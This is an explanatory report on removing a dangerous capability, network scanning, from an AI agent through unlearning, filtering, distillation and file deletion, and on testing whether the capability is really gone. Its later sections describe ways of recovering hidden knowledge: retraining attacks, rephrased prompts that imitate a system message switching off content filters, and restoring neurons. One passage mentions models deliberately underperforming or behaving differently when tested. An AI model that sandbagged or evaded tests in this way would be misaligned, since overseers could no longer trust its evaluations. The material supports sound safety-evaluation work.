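Unlearning changes the model for everyone who uses that copy. If the provider removed network scanning for one company, security firms that rent the same model would lose it too. The provider could run two copies, but would have to test and update both. *CBD* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing a deployed model often also requires validation, approval and redeployment.

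One proposed method is a filter that a customer can put in front of a closed model. The filter uses two small models that start out identical. One stays fixed, and the other is trained to respond differently to requests on the forbidden subject but similarly on everything else. If their responses to a request differ strongly, the filter sends it to the fixed small model. Otherwise, it sends the request to the large model. With this filter, accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions fell to 25.7%, close to guessing, with a score of 52.7% on MMLU. The customer could use the filter for some employees and not others. However, the large model keeps its knowledge, so every request has to pass through the filter.

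An agent can also be instructed to forget something. In *Secure Forgetting*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn a request to forget into detailed instructions for an agent. In a simulated household, the instructions stopped the agent from using a forbidden object in 85% to 98% of tasks on the first attempt, depending on the model, and in all tasks within five attempts. Each attempt requires another query to the rented model.

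Such additions can also increase the computation needed for every request. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) suppresses knowledge by running two small models alongside the large one. If each small model has n weights and the large one has N, the extra computation is about 2n/N of what the large model uses. Two models with one billion weights each would therefore add about 20% to the computation needed to run a model with ten billion. The total extra computation grows with use, whereas an unlearning run takes the same amount however many people use the model.

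### Distillation after unlearning

Ordinary unlearning is cheap but easy to reverse with further training. Lee and colleagues found a more expensive procedure that makes relearning much slower:

1. Suppress the ability with an ordinary unlearning method. The resulting model is the teacher.
2. Create a student, either by giving a new model random weights or by partly randomising a copy of the teacher.
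3. Train the student to match the teacher's predictions on a large amount of text. This step is called distillation.

A student model trained on the outputs of an unlearned teacher picks up little of what remains hidden in the teacher's weights, because those outputs no longer show the ability. In some experiments, students that started from random weights relearned the ability almost as slowly as models retrained on filtered data. But training each student took as many steps as training the original model.

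Partly randomising a copy of the teacher reduces this cost. Each of the student's starting weights is

(1 − α) · teacher's weight + α · β · random number

where β sets the size of the random part. If α is 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and if α is 1, nothing of the teacher remains. Lee and colleagues trained each student until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities to keep, or had gone through the original training data once.

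They then trained the models on the removed ability, as an attacker would, and measured the student's resistance as

(student's score − unlearned model's score) / (filtered model's score − unlearned model's score)

Suppose that after the attack the unlearned model scores 80%, the filtered model 20% and the student 35%. The student's resistance is then (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75, or three-quarters of what filtering and full retraining would achieve.

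Students with a higher α resisted relearning better but needed more training. In the experiment on removing Korean from a bilingual model, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation. In the arithmetic experiment, resistance improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. The strongest setting matched full retraining on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. At an α of 0.6, students needed about 35% of the original training data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one.

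These models had only 100 million and 300 million weights. Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights, but could distil on only 0.015% as much text as its original training had used. At an α of 0.25, the student relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. At 0.6, the score was 25%, the same as guessing. Other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general ability about as well on this model, so the clear advantage in the small experiments has not yet appeared at a larger scale.

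If Gemma needed the same 20–35% of its original two trillion tokens, the student would have to train on 400 to 700 billion. The actual runs used 300 million tokens and took about seven hours on one GPU. At that speed, the full job would take roughly 9,300 to 16,300 GPU-hours.

Distillation also works poorly if unlearning has damaged the teacher. In *DUET* (2026), students that copied a teacher damaged by gradient ascent lost much of their general knowledge and still didn't forget the target properly. A developer therefore has to tune the unlearning step before starting distillation. The extra cost is much smaller if the developer already planned to distil the model, as developers often do to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run. They would only have to unlearn the ability in the large model first.

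### The price of a test

Agents are expensive to test because each task can take dozens of model calls. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for three leading models on five benchmarks. One pass through the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. Across all five benchmarks, the price per task ranged from $0.74 to $12.48. In *Video2World* (2026), which tests newer models on programming tasks based on videos, GPT-6 Astra cost about $6 per task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800.

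Shi and colleagues cut these costs by stopping a run once a classifier is confident that the agent will succeed or fail. This saved 13–26% of steps, and 89–97% of the predictions were correct. Early stopping suits product comparisons better than tests of removal. If the office agent can still scan the network by an unusual route, stopping a run that looks like a failure could hide the remaining capability that the test is meant to detect.

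Unlearned weights also need to be tested for relearning, which can take longer than the removal. Lee and colleagues used seven kinds of retraining attack on Gemma, each at several learning rates, and one short attack took about eight minutes. At eight minutes each, testing every kind at ten learning rates, as in their smaller experiments, would mean 70 attacks and take more than nine hours, compared with seven hours for a distillation run.

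### A hypothetical budget

Suppose the company uses the office agent for two years and changes its model three times, so it uses four releases. The models have downloadable weights, so the company can use either method. Staff time costs $100 an hour, a GPU costs $3 an hour, and an agent run costs $2, which is slightly above the SWE-bench Verified prices. The amounts of work below are invented.

Deleting the files takes 15 minutes. Searching for copies takes 16 hours at first, then four hours at each later release to check what people have added to the library. Each release needs a test of 800 agent runs and 20 hours of staff time.

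If the company also uses unlearning to remove scanning, it spends 50 hours preparing examples for the first model and 25 hours for each later one. Each model requires 20 trial runs of ten GPU-hours each, plus 20 hours of staff time. The company quickly tests each of the 20 resulting versions with 100 agent runs, then runs the full test on the best one.

| Cost | Delete the files | Delete the files and unlearn |
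|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the removal, first release | $25 | $2,625 |
| Finding copies and preparing examples, first release | $1,600 | $6,600 |
| Testing, first release | $3,600 | $7,600 |
| Repeating the work for three more releases | $12,000 | $39,300 |
| Total | $17,225 | $56,125 |

Over all four releases, testing accounts for 84% of the cost of deletion and 54% of the cost of unlearning. If each agent run cost $6, testing would account for 91% of the cost of deletion.

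With distillation, removal becomes the largest cost. At $3 an hour, the estimate for Gemma-2-2B is $28,000 to $49,000 per release, several times the $7,600 for testing. The office agent would probably need a larger model.

Finding copies can also take the most work. A short test may be enough for the exploit for the company's door-access system, but a single missed copy would restore the whole ability, so the company should spend most of its effort on the search.

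For network-check, the company might never reach the later releases in this budget, because the first test could easily show that the office agent still scans well without the file. By then the company would have spent $5,225, and it would have to decide whether to pay for unlearning or take away the agent's command line.

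## How to show that a capability is gone

One successful run shows that an agent still has a capability. The only evidence that the capability is gone is failed runs, and an agent can also fail because the prompt was poor, the task was impossible or the scanner crashed. A tester who claims that the capability is gone therefore has to state what the agent was allowed to use, and needs some reason to think that a failure means inability.

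### Absence within a declared boundary

Lin and colleagues define removal using two thresholds, one for the best recovery of the target capability and one for the loss of other abilities. Both apply within a declared boundary, which specifies the prompts, memory and tools that count. The company might include what an ordinary employee can do with the office agent: write any prompt, and have the agent use its command line, web search and memory. If employees can also add skill files, a test without that option omits the easiest way to restore scanning.

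Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called AUBench around this definition. It uses the 200 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, and the starting models had learned facts about all of them. They made the models unlearn ten authors, whom 200 questions cover, and used 3,800 questions about the other authors to measure what knowledge remained. They then put each model into an agent with a memory store and a search tool. The tool searches 800 saved web pages instead of the live web, so every agent has access to the same material.

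Each cell in the table lists the score on the forgotten authors, then the score on the retained ones. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimisation also uses gradient ascent, but keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

| Model and method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both | Highest score on forgotten authors |
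|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 49.8 / 50.2 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 49.8 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 | 44.7 |
| KL minimisation | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 | 47.9 |
| NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 43.6 / 43.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 43.6 |
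| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 | 22.0 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 | 36.9 |
| NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 | 27.5 |

Someone who tested only the model would have chosen KL minimisation for Qwen3-8B, because it gave the lowest score on the forgotten authors, 16.8%. With memory and search available, the same model scored 36.9%, the highest of the three methods.

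The low scores with search are misleading in a different way. After gradient difference, Qwen3-8B with search scored 4.1% on the forgotten authors but only 5.3% on the retained ones, and it left 58% of the questions about the forgotten authors blank, so the agent had mostly stopped working. The second threshold is meant to reject such agents, but the experiments compare scores without applying either threshold.

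Choosing the first threshold is difficult because of how AUBench scores answers. The score is twice the number of words an answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. In TOFU, the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait. An agent that gave the reference answer but changed the birthplace to Paris, France would score 74%, mostly for repeating the name. To interpret a score of 16.8%, a tester would need to know what an agent that never had the facts would score. Lin and colleagues describe such an agent, but their main results do not include it.

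The paper is also inconsistent about what the memory store contained. The text attributes the higher scores with memory to renewed access to forgotten facts, but according to a caption, the store had no record of the forgotten authors. If the caption is right, memory may have improved the wording of the answers but not their content.

### What a missing file proves

Searching every folder for network-check can prove that the file is gone, but finding out whether the agent can still scan requires having it try. Comparing the agent's performance with and without the file gives an estimate of how much the file added, but doesn't measure how much ability is left.

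In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) wanted to identify skill files that a model no longer needs, so that a public collection could stop offering them to that model. Several published rules retire a file if it makes little or no difference to the agent's score, but a small difference can have two causes.

| Score with the file | Score without it | Difference | Likely explanation | Result of deleting the file |
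|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near zero | The model has the ability | The ability stays |
| High | Low | Large | The file supplies the ability | The agent loses the ability in ordinary runs |
| Low | Low | Near zero | Neither the model nor the file supplies it | The test shows no ability to remove |

Both causes are common. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of 49 public software engineering skills, 39 of which made no difference. For 24 of these, the agent passed every task with or without the skill file. For the other 15, its pass rate was below 100% and was the same either way.

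To measure the unaided score, Wang and colleagues had one model write a task for each skill. The task states a goal but leaves out the know-how in the skill file. A second model then kept only the items in the marking scheme that require that know-how, removing those that any competent attempt would satisfy, such as producing a file. The unaided score is the average share of the remaining items that the agent gets right without the skill file, over three runs.

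A published rule retires a skill file if the model's scores with and without it differ by less than 0.10. This rule removed 57.5% of the skills that neither the model nor the file supplied for Qwen3.6-27B, and 59% to 65% for three other models. Wang and colleagues instead retire a file only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it.

Their rule, based on the unaided score, could not produce the same error in this comparison because that score also determined which skills counted as unsupplied. They therefore chose skills with two tasks, using one to decide whether to retire the skill and the other to determine whether it was unsupplied. In 29 decisions about unsupplied skills, the difference rule retired the skill 45% of the time and their rule 14% of the time.

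Wang and colleagues then deleted from SkillsBench the 18 files that their rule had selected. This changed the average result by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error, whereas deleting every file lowered it by 19.1 points. That is a good result for someone tidying a library, but a company that had deleted those 18 files to remove abilities would have had no detectable effect on the benchmark results.

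### When a low unaided score is evidence

A claim of removal requires a low unaided score on valid tasks, even when testers try hard to make the agent succeed. A score that is too low matters more in a removal test than in *Beyond Gain*, where it makes the library keep a file it doesn't need. In a removal test, it leads the company to conclude wrongly that the office agent can no longer scan.

Wang and colleagues check whether each task is valid mainly to guard against scores that are too high, since a model might succeed at a task that never required the skill. They accept a task only if the skill file raises at least one other model's score by more than 0.1. Of 1,165 tasks, 844 passed this check. Among the tasks on which Qwen3.6-27B had scored at least 0.8 unaided, only 52.6% passed, so nearly half of the apparent evidence that the model knew a skill came from tasks that may not have tested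 it.

A removal test also has to exclude tasks that no agent could pass, for example because of a fault in the test network. The check in *Beyond Gain* helps a little, since some model has to do better with the file, but an improvement from 0.10 to 0.21 would pass it. Before deleting network-check, the company should therefore confirm that the office agent can complete each task with the file, and drop any task that the agent fails.

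Pass-or-fail marking can also make a capability look absent when it isn't. On 28 of the 59 SkillsBench tests that passed the validity check, no run got every item right, with or without the skill file, so every run scores zero under pass-or-fail marking. Yet without the file, the agent got an average of 55.5% of the relevant items right. For a dangerous ability, the tester should record these partial successes.

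Testing a skill on many different tasks is more informative than repeating a few tasks many times. In *Beyond Gain*, average scores from repeated runs of one task had a reliability of 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement, but scores on two different tasks for the same skill had a reliability of only 0.41. With three runs per skill, running three tasks once each would misclassify 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times. Switching from one of the four models to another also changed the verdict for 14% to 23% of skills, so a claim about the office agent applies only to the model that the company tested.

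The unaided runs in *Beyond Gain* were ordinary attempts. Such runs are a reasonable test for managing a skill library but too weak to support a safety claim. Testers trying to elicit scanning could name a suitable program, divide the job into steps, let the agent search for documentation, and have it retry after each failure.

Strong elicitation can accidentally teach a model the missing ability. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations introduce so much new information that they may reteach the model during the test. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed a two-group relearning test that avoids this problem.

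When testing with prompts, a tester can give the same hints to a model that never had the ability. If that model also succeeds, the hints may have supplied what was missing. Even then, the boundary determines whether the success counts. If employees can paste scanning guides into the office agent and it can then scan, the company hasn't removed scanning within that boundary.

### Questioning an unlearned model

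Standard tests of unlearning can miss knowledge that a different question brings out. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a model with three billion weights on all of TOFU's fictional authors, then applied four methods to make it unlearn two of them. They first measured Forget Quality, a TOFU metric that statistically compares the model with one that never trained on those two authors. The best score is 1.

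Next, a second model rephrased the 40 questions about the forgotten authors in eight styles and rewrote prompts that failed. One style invoked the authority of academic research, and another imitated a system message that had switched off content filters. A third model then rated how much of the correct answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1. Any rating above 0.2 counted as recovery.

| Method | Forget Quality | Average recovery over eight styles | Recovery with the best style |
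|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% | not reported |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 95.0% |

SimNPO had a 74.7% recovery rate despite its near-perfect Forget Quality. The last column is closer to the worst case that Lin and colleagues define. Recovery also depended heavily on the test format. After AltPO, it was 45% with multiple-choice prompts and 90% with imitation system messages.

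These percentages probably overstate how many facts the models revealed. After SimNPO, one response listed an author's father as an architect and his mother as a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judging model scored the response 0.739, well above the threshold. A person who reviewed ten responses without seeing the automatic ratings agreed with them on seven. In the other three, the judging model had counted two wrong answers as recovery and missed one correct answer. Ten responses hand-picked by the researchers are too few to estimate the error rate.

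Gupta and colleagues also give no recovery rate for a model that never learned about the authors. Such a model might invent answers with the right name and sentence structure, and some could pass the 0.2 threshold. Without that rate, a tester can't tell how far 72.8% exceeds what invented answers alone would score.

Some of the recovered answers are too specific to be guesses. After unlearning with AltPO, for instance, the model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as an award one author had received. The study shows that a determined questioner can still recover facts after these methods are applied, though the exact share is uncertain.

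The two measures seem to disagree partly because of what Forget Quality measures, and unusual prompts may not be the main reason. Even the plainest of the eight prompt styles, which told the model to answer from its training data and give the full facts, recovered 77.5% to 82.5%. However, the questioning model could also rewrite these prompts after a failure.

Gupta and colleagues found leaks in only 2.95% of cases when they asked the same 40 questions in seven other languages, but they used a different measure for these, based on word overlap. They found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese and the most in German. If the models answered in those languages and the scoring program compared the answers with English text, it could easily have missed correct ones.

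### Evidence from inside the model

A multiple-choice score can fall because a model has lost the answer or because it can no longer select the right letter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic checked which had happened in published models meant to have unlearned the material behind WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

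A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed results. In the usual test, a model picks A, B, C or D. Some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

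The report describes two ways the answers stayed hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted as a trigger that disrupted the model's internal calculations. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test had this effect. In models that had undergone gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or a method called TAR, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers before later layers suppressed it. Neurons that were active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, or several hundred times as active with TAR.

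Changing the models' internal activity gave stronger evidence than the rankings alone. In several models, the researchers returned a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers ranked first again.

The researchers' other results make it less likely that those neurons contained the missing facts and that restoring them put the facts back. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. According to 新智元, the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, so a few dozen neurons would have little room for the answers to many different questions.

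In another experiment, models' activations on cybersecurity questions had all shifted in one direction after unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. When the researchers removed only that direction, the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction adds no facts about cybersecurity, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

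A model that can pick the correct answer out of four may still be unable to carry out an attack or scan a network. The remaining nine models can't be counted as true removals either, since a correct answer that doesn't rank first may still be recoverable another way.

### Whether inspection can replace behavioral tests

Inspecting a model's internals can disprove a claim of removal. If a small internal change brings back answers without teaching them, the model still had the information. But an inspection can also miss information that is still there. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether unlearned models still had knowledge that was masked by their usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. The experimenters removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals. In the one model where they could do this properly, accuracy on hazardous biology questions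 did not recover, and the results ruled out an improvement of more than 1.4 percentage points. This suggests that refusals weren't masking the knowledge in that model, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is absent.

Results on a related problem suggest how much it helps to inspect a model's internals. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 58 modified models, each with a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word. Claude did not know how the models had been trained. 新智元 reports that Claude identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the models' outputs. This rose to 61% when it could also amplify the main changes made by the extra training, and to 75% when it could read individual neurons as well. A quarter of the audits still failed, although every model had a hidden behaviour to find.

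Shankar and colleagues think testing a model's outputs is not enough, but they describe direct inspection as an open problem. They know of no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting, and no standard benchmark in which the attacker can inspect the weights and adapt to the unlearning method.

Inspection may become more important as models improve. A model may deliberately score below its ability, or recognise a test and behave differently in ordinary use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a concern at Anthropic that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because more of the models' thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

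For an agent, however, inspecting the weights can't replace behavioral tests, because it misses whatever the agent can get from its memory, files and tools. Someone with access to the weights should inspect them for weaknesses in the removal, then test whether the complete agent can exploit those weaknesses.

### How much a series of failures proves

Suppose an agent fails n independent tests in a row, and its true chance of success on each is p. The probability of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

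p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When an agent fails all n independent attempts at a task, a tester can calculate a 95% upper bound on its true success rate. If the true rate were higher than this bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. With 108 failures and no successes, the bound is 2.7%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 failures and no successes.

The formula uses the number of independent tests, which may be much smaller than the number of runs. In the household study by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol with the full skill files carried out none of the 108 forbidden requests, but there were only 12 skill bundles, with nine runs in each. If the runs within a bundle always had the same outcome, the study would have only 12 independent cases, and the upper bound would be 22%. The right bound is probably between 2.7%, which treats all 108 runs as independent, and 22%,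 depending on how closely the runs in each bundle agree.

The bound also applies only to the collection of tasks that the company sampled at random. If every task in that collection requires Nmap, the agent might fail all 300 sampled tasks and still be able to scan with a script of its own. An intruder will also look for cases that the testers missed, rather than choosing tasks or prompts at random.

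Even a low success rate may be too high if someone can keep trying. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the company's boundary allows 100 attempts, each test should allow the same number and count the agent as successful if any of them works.

### A test sequence for network scanning

The company could test the office agent on small virtual networks, isolated from its real one. A program would create each network with different machines and addresses, and plant known weaknesses such as outdated software or an exposed service. The same program could then count how many weaknesses the agent found, so the company would not have to rely on another model's judgement. The networks should differ in ways that call for different scanning methods, because three hundred networks that differ only in their addresses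 might amount to a single independent test.

If the company removes scanning by deleting skill files, it could test the result as follows:

1. Declare the boundary. It should list the model, harness, tools, memory and user permissions, and state how many attempts a user gets and whether users may supply instructions or files.
2. Run the agent with network-check on every candidate task. Keep the tasks that it completes, and set aside 300 that nobody will use until the final test.
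3. Run the agent without the file on some of the other tasks. If it still finds most of the weaknesses, deletion alone will not remove the ability, and the company can stop here.
4. Delete every copy of the file and every residual copy within the boundary. Search again to confirm that they are gone, and start a new session.
5. Use the practice tasks to look for the best way to elicit scanning. Testers should try other scanning programs, home-made scripts, step-by-step requests, web searches and the agent's memory.
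6. Run the strongest approach on the 300 reserved tasks. Record partial successes and check the logs for blank answers, refusals and software faults. Repeat any test in which the scanner or the network failed.
7. Test fault-finding and the other abilities that the company wants to keep, and use matched permission tests to check the rules that were in the deleted file.

Suppose the agent fails all 300 tasks and the tasks are independent. The company can then report, with 95% confidence, that this agent succeeds on at most 1% of such tasks when users have the declared access and use the best approach the testers found. A single confirmed success would show that the capability remains within the boundary, though it might be rare.

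For an unlearned model, the company should first delete the skill files, so that they don't hide or distort the effect of the unlearning. The sequence then changes:

1. Declare the boundary as before, and also state whether anyone within it can change the weights.
2. Give the original and unlearned models the same questions about scanning, without tools. Use free answers and multiple choice, and compare the probabilities of the full answers. If possible, include a model that never learned to scan.
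3. Put the unlearned model into the complete agent and look for the best elicitation method on the practice tasks, with memory and tools available. Then run the 300 reserved tasks.
4. If users can supply instructions, repeat the agent test with a copy of network-check in the prompt.
5. If users can change the weights, try further training on scanning examples and try reversing the internal changes that unlearning made. Apply the same training to the model that never learned to scan, if there is one.
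6. Score fault-finding, reading scan reports and checking firewall rules separately, before and after unlearning.

If people outside the company can download the weights, 300 failed scans are little evidence of what those people could do after retraining the model. The company should then retrain the agent to scan and report how many examples and how much computation that took. If a comparable model that never learned to scan needs about as much training, that is good evidence that the unlearning removed the ability. If the unlearned model needs far less, its weights probably still contain part of the ability.
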